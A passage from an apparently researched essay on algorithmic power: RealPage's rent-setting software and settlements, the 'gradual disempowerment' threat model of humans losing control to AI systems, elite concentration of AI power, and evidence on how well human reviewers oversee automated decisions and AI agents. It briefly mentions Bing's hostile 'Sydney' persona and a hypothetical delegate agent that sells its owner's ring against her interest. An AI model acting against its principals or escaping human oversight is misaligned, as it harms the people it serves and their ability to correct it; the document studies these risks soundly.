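If similar flats nearby rented for between $1,800 and $2,200, the software would never recommend less than $1,800 but could recommend more than $2,200. A second rule, the "governor", applied to daily changes. If the model calculated that the best rent had risen from $2,000 to $2,040 and would bring in more revenue than the day before, it recommended $2,040. If conditions had weakened and the best rent had fallen to $1,960, it recommended the recent average instead.

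A third rule, "revenue protection", applied when the software predicted that a landlord would miss its target for new tenants. The software then lowered the target and calculated the rent that would earn the most from that smaller number of tenants. In June 2023 a landlord with many empty flats complained that "something in your model is broken" because rents weren't falling. RealPage replied that, according to the model, leasing fewer flats at higher prices would bring in more revenue.

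Landlords could enter a different rent each morning, but they couldn't turn off revenue protection. So RealPage, rather than its customers, fully controlled the objective function. Landlords that used RealPage's advisers had also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy.

### What was left for renters to negotiate

RealPage's own figures, cited in the complaint, show that landlords offered concessions such as a free month or a waived fee on about 30% of flats in 2013 and on under 15% in 2023. The company advised landlords in writing to "Eliminate concessions". It told letting staff to quote the exact price for the chosen flat, date and lease length, and not to show renters the full table of prices. Renters could still get a lower rent by moving in on another date or signing for 11 months instead of 12, changes that helped the landlord spread out its vacancies.

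Concessions also depend on how many flats are empty, so RealPage's advice may not explain the whole decline. But a landlord who knows that nearby competitors received the same advice has less reason to fear losing tenants to them.

Rent-setting software can weaken renters' bargaining power even if they never use it. If a renter can get a similar flat across the road for $1,900, a landlord can't ask for much more than that. But if the building across the road uses the same software and follows this landlord's increases, its rent may rise to $1,960. The renter can still refuse the first flat, but the alternative now costs $60 more a month, so they have less power to bargain.

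RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for rent-setting software. That is a share of the software market, not of all flats, so many renters could presumably find a landlord who set rents without it. Renters had less choice in some places. The plaintiffs counted 595 postal districts with at least 1,000 flats in larger buildings where five or fewer landlords managed more than half of those flats.

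### How much did rents rise?

One landlord told RealPage that within eleven months of adopting YieldStar it had raised rents by more than 25%, stopped offering concessions, and "brought the rest of the Comps [competing buildings] rents up with us". This is a single landlord's account, and its rents might have risen anyway. In its sales pitch, RealPage also told potential customers that they could outperform their competitors by 2–7%, which they could do by filling more flats as well as by charging more.

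The money that renters have recovered doesn't measure the effect either, because it reflects both sides' views of their chances in court as well as any overcharge. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in the renters' own lawsuit, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Divided among the 3 million flats whose landlords used the two main programs, that is about $120 each for seven years of rent, before any legal costs. According to Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the two sides settled to avoid the risk and cost of further litigation. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

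### What the government's settlement changes

RealPage pays no penalty under its settlement with the federal government, as Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) notes. Instead it has to change the software. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the terms, which RealPage agreed to follow while a court considered them:

| Feature | As the government alleged | Under the settlement |
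|---|---|---|
| Rivals' private data | Used to calculate each day's price | Banned from daily pricing, with narrow exceptions; training data must be at least 12 months old |
| Price limits | Firm floor, flexible ceiling | Equal flexibility up and down, which the landlord sets |
| Target for new tenants | Lowered automatically to protect revenue | RealPage may not lower it artificially |
| Auto-accept | On by default limits, with pressure to widen them | Each landlord sets its own limits |
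| Rejecting a price | Harder than accepting it | RealPage may not obstruct it or reward acceptance |

In the example above, a landlord that lets the software go 5% over the $2,200 ceiling, to $2,310, must also let it go 5% under the $1,800 floor, to $1,710. A monitor will check the company's compliance for at least three years and can interview its staff. The government can inspect the code.

Critics think the settlement is too lenient. One critic quoted by Common Dreams objects that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" The objection has some force, because landlords who run the same formula on the same public figures may still move their rents together. The settlement reduces that risk by limiting local models and making landlords choose more of their own settings, but it doesn't remove the common formula.

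Blackstone's property company LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million to settle rent-fixing claims, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. A group of states has argued in court that the federal deal with RealPage leaves their own claims against the company intact, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

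### Is the software at fault?

Defenders of these tools can point out that the settlement lets RealPage keep running its software. If the government is right that new data rules and symmetrical limits will restore competition, the harm came from particular design choices rather than from calculating rents by computer. A housing association could use the same forecasts to fill empty flats quickly at rents people can afford.

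Supporters of algorithmic management make a similar case. According to Dubal, they say it makes schedules more flexible and corrects long-standing pay gaps by sex and race. She agrees that, with suitable laws, technology could help make workplaces fairer and more democratic, but finds that research on existing systems casts doubt on these benefits. Scanner data that triggers warnings could also show that a work target is injuring people. A union could use pay records to find out that Dana gets €5 and Emil €7.

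The defenders have a point, but employers and landlords buy the software, and they have little reason to choose an objective that raises their wage bill or lowers the rents they collect. RealPage changed its guardrails in response to a lawsuit by prosecutors, not requests from renters. The Uber and Ola drivers had no comparable way to force a change, even after they won access to the data.

### Measured against the three tests

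The tests of algorithmic autocracy are whether people can refuse a decision, contest it, and replace the system. App couriers can usually refuse by declining a job or logging off, but those who depend on the income may not be able to afford to stay logged off, and a rival app may work the same way. Couriers often can't learn why they got an offer or lost an account, and they have no vote on the formula. A courier without savings, a union or the protection of the EU directive has little ability to do any of the three. A unionised warehouse worker managed by the same kind of software is better placed, because the union can contest warnings and may be able to bargain over the system.

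Renters do somewhat better on the first test. Nobody has to take a particular flat, and many landlords don't use RealPage, although moving is expensive and people need to live somewhere. They do badly on the second, because a renter who received a quote could not see the rivals' data behind it. As for replacing the system, tenants could not have removed the guardrails by a vote, but public prosecutors and class-action lawyers got them changed. It took about four years from the first renters' lawsuits in late 2022 to the approval of their settlement. The federal terms expire seven years after the court enters them, and the government can end them after four.

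## How a loss of bargaining power could become permanent

The renters in the RealPage case and the families in Boston had little power over the software, but the renters could turn to prosecutors and the courts, and the families to elected politicians, all of whom still had a reason to respond. Local losses of bargaining power would add up to a catastrophe only if those institutions stopped responding too.

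Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing power, and without any sudden jump in what AI can do. They call people disempowered when they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people things they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
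2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If machines supply the work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards results that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. Economies, states and cultures shape one another, so trouble in one can spread to the rest.
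6. If they all drift away from what people want, people end up disempowered, perhaps so badly that they can't secure food and shelter.

### What firms and governments need people for

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms therefore depend on people as both workers and customers. A strike works because the firm can't easily replace everyone who walks out. If it could hire capable AI workers the same afternoon, the union would lose its leverage even though striking was still legal.

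Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If taxes on wages bring in 60 of every 100 euros a government collects, a general strike threatens more than half of its revenue. If AI companies later pay 90 of every 100 euros, the same strike threatens at most 10. Citizens can still vote, but the government has much less to lose by ignoring them between elections, or by cancelling the next one. Automated forces might also obey whoever controls them, even when ordered to attack a crowd, which human soldiers and police officers can refuse to do.

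The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, can act more independently of their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. It still taxes its workers and needs them, so it isn't a full test, but it suggests that good institutions can survive the loss of some of the pressures that helped create them. The theory also has trouble explaining why many democracies treat retired people well although they no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a pensioner's vote counts only because other people, whom the state does need, would object if it didn't. They admit that it is hard to judge how much the state's dependence on its people matters, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

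They make a similar argument about culture. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. If AI systems create ideas and pass them on to each other, a harmful idea could survive without a healthy human community. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, the writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now make unrelated models behave like it. They say this did little harm. It is also weak evidence for a claim about whole cultures.

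### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy state would protect people from an economy that no longer needs them, partly because institutions can influence each other for any purpose. Companies can use money to influence the same state that voters can use to restrain them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades shaping both policy and public attitudes.

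State support can also make people vulnerable in a new way. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays a basic income to everyone who has lost a job. The payment keeps people out of poverty, but they now depend on the government for their income, while it no longer depends on them for taxes. If the government later wants to cut the payment, they have little leverage except their votes.

Competition pushes companies and countries to automate decisions. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its army or economy may fall behind its rivals.

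Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people grow richer while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks and prosperity hides the change. They also describe a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. The mild outcome needs fewer assumptions, and it would already matter for bargaining because people would live well but be unable to renegotiate the terms. It is much less certain that destitution would follow. Kulveit and colleagues describe ways it could happen but don't estimate how likely it is.

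*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, no such event is needed, and people might never be able to name the year in which they lost control.

### A small elite that needs nobody

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho worries more about a few people with AI than about AI itself. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome.

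The process begins when governments that want growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy and data, and help to finance them. With cheap capital and light regulation, these companies buy up their suppliers and many of the firms that use AI. Once other firms have dismissed staff and rebuilt their operations around AI, the AI companies can raise their prices and take most of the profit. They could even cut off a firm or a whole country. Carvalho compares this to a national strike, though the power to withhold labour would then belong to the owners of the machines instead of the workers.

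Carvalho thinks democratic institutions would weaken for a related reason. European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes endangered them and stopped production. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food. Carvalho imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which farm the family's land and clean its house. The family pays no wages and sells nothing, so it pays no income or sales tax, and it has no material interest in whether anyone else is healthy or educated.

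Economic concentration depends on a few companies keeping their lead. As Carvalho was finishing his essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model, which he thought made a less concentrated outcome more likely. Nobody can use advanced AI to blackmail a country if anyone can run it. But he points out that elites might stop needing workers however many companies sell AI. His robot factory is less convincing as a threat to public finances, since a government can tax land and buildings even if the family that owns them never sells anything. The government would need the power to make the family pay, however, and Carvalho fears it would have lost that power.

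### Why people might be unable to go back

Several obstacles could stop people from regaining bargaining power they had lost. The simplest is that they may have nothing left to withhold, since a strike exerts no economic pressure when nobody needs the strikers' work.

People may also have lost the skill to run things themselves. Carvalho describes a student who learns that an AI system has gone from beating half of human competitors at coding to beating 85%. The student decides not to learn to code, as do many others, so the next generation is weaker at coding and firms have more reason to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over. But AI's success doesn't always discourage people from learning. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, players studied the moves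 of AI systems, and in 2023 one player beat a top program by exploiting a weakness. People can also relearn a lost skill if they have time and someone to teach them.

Dependence is a separate problem, because people may know how to work without a system and still be unable to stop using it safely. A hospital might have several nurses who can write a rota by hand, but if the same software also orders medicines and assigns beds, switching it off could endanger patients for weeks. The longer an organisation builds around a system, the more expensive it becomes to leave, which lets the supplier charge more.

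Decisions may also come too fast for anyone to contest. Residents who can argue about an annual city budget would have no time to argue about a price that changes a thousand times in a morning. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and expect that reviewing it may require more AI. But speed alone need not make the loss of bargaining power permanent. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and a regulator could slow down other systems if it still had the authority.

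Finally, whoever runs the system may control the means of objecting to it. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) recalls that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. This was hugely expensive, and AI could watch everyone for a fraction of the cost. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the purchases helped to suppress it. This obstacle has the firmest evidence, and it may be the hardest to remove, because people must be able to meet and complain before they can tackle the other four.

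A single obstacle rarely makes a loss of bargaining power permanent. Citizens who have lost a skill but kept the vote can elect a government that pays for training. But if they have lost the skill, depend on the system every day and risk arrest for organising against it, each problem makes the others harder to solve.

### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

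The experts rated only risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones.

One risk was the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI. The experts rated its severity at 3.47 out of 5 on average, the fourth highest, and put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 18%, or 11% with precautions. When the whole panel chose their top three concerns from the full list, 23.5% included this one, and only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often.

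The experts were less alarmed about loss of human agency, which covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. It was not among the five most severe risks, and they put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 5% to 10% with precautions. One participant, who mentioned gradual disempowerment by name, estimated 10% without precautions and 5% with them. Another feared that people would come to rely so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not "just turn it off" when something went wrong.

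These figures are not probabilities of permanent disempowerment, because the study counted any financial loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as global "authoritarian lock-in". One participant observed that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would reach that threshold if they were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole was flourishing. The five-year limit also leaves out most of a slow loss of bargaining power.

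Saeri and colleagues add that experts who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Different but overlapping groups rated the two risks, so the gap between the ratings is only a rough guide. Still, the panel seems to have been more afraid of what powerful people will do with AI than of people handing their decisions to it.

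### Human rulers and rival machines

That ranking supports a common objection to talk of algorithmic autocracy, that human rulers who use AI are the nearer danger. Carvalho agrees, and says that it matters "who controls those who control the AI". The objection is right about priorities, because governments and companies already exist, want power, and can buy surveillance tools.

The danger of dictatorship and the danger of losing control to AI both grow from the same loss of bargaining power. Past dictators had to keep enough soldiers, officials and workers on their side, and a coup or an uprising could remove them if they failed. A dictator with automated police and an automated economy could rule with far fewer supporters. The dictator might also come to rely on AI for information and advice, as the Ming emperors relied on their secretaries, and lose control of the outcome while still giving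 orders.

Others hope that competition and constitutional checks will prevent any single ruler. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that no government, company or well-meaning AI should have a monopoly on intelligence. He credits the survival of the United States over 250 years to its checks and balances, not to the quality of its presidents. He worries that concentrated power could be the "default path", and wants developers and legislators to distribute power from the start, because a centralised system may never give it back.

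Kulveit and colleagues would answer that rivalry can make matters worse. If a hundred companies each let AI run almost everything because the others do, workers and customers might be unable to refuse, contest or replace the decisions that govern their lives. Political scientists wouldn't call this an autocracy, because no company rules the rest. Competition protects people much better against a dictator than against losing influence to a whole system. Courts, unions and legislatures offer more protection against that loss, if they can still stop a company or an agency that ignores them.

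Barak also rejects the idea that market forces must push people to cede control, arguing that an economy is ultimately about what humans value. That seems true only of humans with money to spend. If most people lost their incomes, markets would respond to those who still had money.

### AI on the citizens' side

AI could also give people more power against officials and firms. Krier expects this from agents that bargain for their users, and Page expects something similar in politics. Citizens could have an AI model check a minister's claim within seconds and compare it with what the minister said last year. In Brazil, activists launched a project in 2016 that uses software called Rosie to find and publish suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Doing this by hand would take volunteers an enormous amount of time.

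Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people, in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones, by about as much as those who used an ordinary internet search. The result suggests that AI doesn't leave voters worse informed, but it doesn't show that AI gives them an advantage they lacked before.

Page's hopeful scenario requires AI models to serve each user and the companies behind them to have little influence over the models' political output. Even then, information helps only people who can act on it, as the Uber and Ola drivers found. Rosie's findings matter because Brazilian politicians have to win elections. AI can make citizens much more effective, but only if they already have some power.

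### Would people let it happen?

Most players in Zhu and colleagues' trading game preferred not to delegate. A shopper can easily make the same choice, but it is harder for a firm whose competitors have automated, and harder still for a country that fears its neighbours. A law that applies to every firm removes much of that pressure, just as a minimum wage stops employers from undercutting each other on pay. But Kulveit and colleagues expect such laws to be mainly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it.

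In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that accounts like these underestimate how hard people will fight back. He observes that feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, and that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, as if nobody would reflect on what was happening. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door, which people may or may not walk through.

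This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and protest, mostly to explain why each would become less effective. But Jedlička has found a gap. Opposition is likely to start early, while people still have leverage, and *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about how strong it would be then. Parents in Boston defeated a timetable in two weeks. People also react to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, workers who expect to be replaceable in five years have good reason to strike now.

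Jedlička doesn't promise that early resistance would be peaceful or successful. His "social singularity" is a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, and it could happen before that AI arrives. He thinks the future could branch or reverse in ways that a prediction of steady decline leaves out. That makes permanent disempowerment less certain, but some of the other branches involve serious conflict.

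### People whom bargaining already leaves out

A last objection is that bargaining power was never shared fairly. Many people have no union or savings and live in countries where their vote counts for little. A program that gave their interests generous weight might serve them better than negotiations they can't join. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this objection and say they aren't claiming that today's institutions are just or satisfy everyone.

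The program could be an improvement for someone in that position. But excluded groups have often won concessions by becoming too disruptive to ignore. If Carvalho is right about why European elites extended the vote and built welfare states, people with almost no formal power gained both by threatening to cause disorder and disrupt production. Automation could take that threat away from groups that have not yet had the chance to use it.

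## People who review or veto individual decisions

Governments and companies often respond to worries about automation by keeping a human in the loop, a person who must approve an automated decision, or can change it, before it takes effect. This is a weaker protection than bargaining, because the reviewer usually works for the organisation that runs the software. A case officer who can overrule a welfare-fraud score may help a family, but the family has no veto. Even so, a good reviewer could correct many wrong decisions, including ones about people who have no union or lawyer.

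### One benefit decision, four places for a person

Imagine an American benefits office where a program reads payslips and sets each household's monthly food benefit. Marta's December payslip from a bakery includes $300 of Christmas overtime. The program treats the overtime as regular income and cuts her benefit from $400 to $310. The office could assign a person to catch the mistake at any of four points.

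A caseworker could approve every award before the office pays it. If she opens the payslip, she will see the overtime and can phone Marta to ask whether it will continue. But if she has 200 awards to approve in a seven-hour day, she has about two minutes for each and will probably look only at the total. She is also unlikely to notice that her colleagues are approving the same mistake in hundreds of other cases.

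The office could instead send her only the cases that the program marks as uncertain. She would have more time for each one. But Marta's payslip is easy to read, so the program doesn't mark her case and nobody looks at it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on whether those reviewers are competent.

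*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the main American food-benefit programme, suggests how many errors might get past such a system. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. For every 100 detectable errors, reviewers would therefore fix 64 and would also have to check about 20 correct cases that the AI had flagged by mistake.

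The AI cannot detect some kinds of error. Even if it flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions would reach the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, compared with 27 if they also continued ordinary reviews. However, the 80% success rate for human reviewers is an assumption, not a measured result.

A supervisor could monitor the results as a whole, notice that benefits for bakery and shop workers fall every January, and stop the program until someone fixes it. Monitoring is the best way to find a repeated mistake, but it rarely reveals an isolated one. By the time a pattern appears, many households have already received the wrong amount. If the office doesn't record where claimants work, the supervisor may never see the pattern.

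Marta could also appeal. She knows better than anyone that the overtime has ended, and her appeal doesn't depend on the program marking her case as uncertain. But she has to notice the error, know that she can appeal, and manage on $90 less while she waits. Appeals also miss most overpayments, because people rarely appeal when they're paid too much.

An office can combine these posts, for example by telling the supervisor whenever several appeals concern the same mistake. But none of them helps Marta if the rules count one-off overtime as regular income, because then the program has worked correctly. Only the people who set the program's goals could change that, which is why Iyad Rahwan proposes putting "society in the loop" as well.

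### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to defer too much to software, and so miss errors that one had enough information to catch. Psychologists were studying it in airline pilots by the 1990s. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, contrasts it with algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake give its advice too little weight, even though it still does better than a human would. So a reviewer can fail both by approving bad decisions and by overruling good ones.

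In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen published experiments in which members of the public made predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering more than 100 experiments, found a similar pattern. On average, a human and an AI system together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the human was better and to hurt when the AI was. Zhu and colleagues point out that few of those experiments formally divided the authority to decide, so the result is weak evidence about arrangements where people and software handle different cases.

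In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Worse, he thought, a promise of human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when it fails. He wanted agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the planned form of review works.

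Newer evidence is more mixed. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people checked matches made by commercial face-recognition software. At the strictest setting, where the software makes the fewest false matches, they caught about 80% of those that remained. Their sensitivity, a measure of how well they could tell false matches from true ones, was about 1. With that sensitivity and an 80% catch rate, the standard formula implies that they probably also rejected more than 40% of true matches.

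In the same study, reviewers did worse as the settings became stricter, presumably because the remaining mistakes involved people who looked very similar. Better software can therefore make reviewers less effective without making the overall results worse. If a stricter setting cuts false matches from 100 to 10 and the share that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 80%, the number that get through still falls from 10 to 2.

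Reviewers can also be confident and wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They felt sure of the results but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed them. This is worrying because the same paper cites a survey of 86 AI systems in real use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

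*Man and machine* describes a 2025 study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges may have been good at picking out useful information that the algorithm lacked. When researchers added such information to a statistical model, the model predicted these judges' decisions better and the weaker judges' decisions worse. But judges who use discretion can also act on prejudice. The review cites work by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that race, age, marital status and employment all helped to predict when sentences would depart from the algorithm's advice.

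This research has serious limits. *Man and machine* cites a systematic review that judged more than half of its studies to be at serious risk of bias. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on oversight is theoretical or uses artificial tasks, and that it reveals little about what overseers do at work. Green was right that nobody should assume a reviewer will catch the errors, but the face-recognition study and the better judges count against his more general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. An office will have to test its own caseworkers to find out how well they do this.

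### Advisers, coaches and delegates

In their chip-trading experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared an AI system whose suggestions people could overrule with one that acted for them. The 243 participants played in 81 groups of three. In each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned an average bonus of $4.50 on top of a $10 fee.

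Each group played three games with the same AI model, which acted as an adviser in one, a coach in another and a delegate in the third. Players could change the adviser's suggestions and disregard the coach's comments, but they couldn't veto the delegate's moves. On any turn, they could also choose to play without the AI.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum possible gain that groups achieved | 54% | 56% | 62% |
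| Players who liked this kind of help best | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Share of offers that players made with the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Joint gain per accepted offer, with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted offer, by hand | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The other 21% of players preferred no AI. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved 54% of the possible gain, so only the delegate seems to have made much difference. Even that result is shaky, because it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for the three kinds of help tested (p = 0.10). The comparison group also came from the earlier experiment, although the recruitment, pay and rules were the same.

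Zhu and colleagues think people lost much of the benefit of the AI's advice by changing or ignoring it. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. After hearing from the coach, only 31% changed their own offer. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their first answer 96% of the time, even if the coach disagreed. On their own, people preferred cautious trades such as one chip for one chip, which look fair but often leave both sides with less than they could have had.

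The table only partly supports this explanation. Players used the adviser more often than the delegate, and the AI-assisted offers that others accepted were almost equally good in both games, but the offers people made by hand were much better in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' offers improved trading for everyone, but they accept that the stronger players may have chosen to play by hand when the only alternative was to give up control. Time pressure may also have mattered, because players had 60 seconds to make a proposal and the AI took about 10 seconds to respond, which left people with an adviser or coach less time to think.

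The experiment is somewhat reassuring about exploitation. Players who never used the delegate for their own offers still gained 22% more than players in the earlier experiment, though the difference narrowly missed significance even before any correction. Players did not know which of their opponents' offers came from an AI, and they might have been more suspicious and traded less if they had.

### Why a costly veto can be worth having

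Even if the adviser's users really did give up 8% of the possible gain by keeping the final say, their choice may have been reasonable, because a veto also works as insurance. Suppose that in 19 weeks out of 20, an agent earns its owner €10 a week more than she would have earned herself. In the twentieth week it sells her grandmother's ring, which is worth €500 to her, for €100. She has gained €190 and lost €400, so she would have been better off with a veto, even if keeping it meant giving up the extra €10 in each of the other 19 weeks.

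That could not happen in the chip game, because every chip had an assigned value and no player could have a private reason to refuse a profitable trade. A refusal in the game mostly just lost money. Real people often have such reasons, like the nurse whose concert nobody had entered into the rota program, and the ward would learn from her refusal that the program was missing something.

The game also can't measure the value of consent. The healthcare workers whom Uhde and colleagues surveyed cared about taking part as well as about the outcome, but the game's score counts only chips. It also leaves out any trust that a fair one-for-one swap might build between people who have to deal with each other for years. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that human caution could be worth more in such relationships than in a nine-turn game between strangers.

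But the preference for the adviser doesn't show that people would knowingly accept worse results to keep control either. The instructions deliberately didn't mention that the AI played better than most people, so the players who preferred the adviser may not have realised they were making that trade-off.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window as one compromise. The agent puts a proposed deal in a queue, and the deal goes ahead unless the owner objects in time. This would save the owner from approving every deal, but not if she feels she must check them all anyway. And a worker who has ten seconds to reject a shift while driving has no real veto. The length of the window and who sets it therefore matter a great deal.

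### The right to a human under Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision, and have a human intervene.

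The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated people's credit scores but left the lending decisions to banks. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it includes real reflection. On that reading, a caseworker who approves 200 awards a day without looking at them doesn't take those decisions outside Article 22.

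People also need reasons before they can contest a decision. In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Another Mondaq commentary explains that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. This is more useful than a copy of the algorithm, which most people couldn't read. But the description explains only one person's case, so it falls short of Lazar's publicity requirement.

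These rights may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text, circulated among national governments, that appeared to drop this change. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later, Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had no position yet. The existing Article 22 applies until the governments and the Parliament agree on a new text. Platform workers have separate rights to human review in countries that have put the Platform Work Directive into law.

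### The AI Act's postponed duty

Unlike Article 22, which covers individual decisions, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers software design. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

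These duties are not binding yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

Many systems already in use on the starting date will remain exempt for longer, because the rules cover them only if their design later changes significantly. A company that starts using hiring software in November 2027 may never have to comply if the software's design doesn't change much. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

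*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the act's duty to make people aware of automation bias falls mainly on the companies that supply AI systems, and that the act doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but only the organisation that uses the system can give a caseworker more than two minutes per case. The act requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it sets no minimum time for a review.

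### What a real review needs

Reviewers need the authority to change a decision without being punished for it. RealPage allegedly made it harder for landlords' staff to reject a recommended rent than to accept it. Niu points out that even without such pressure, officials are exposed to more blame for overruling software than for following it. An office could correct this imbalance by asking for a short reason for approvals as well as rejections, and by not counting overrides against anyone's performance.

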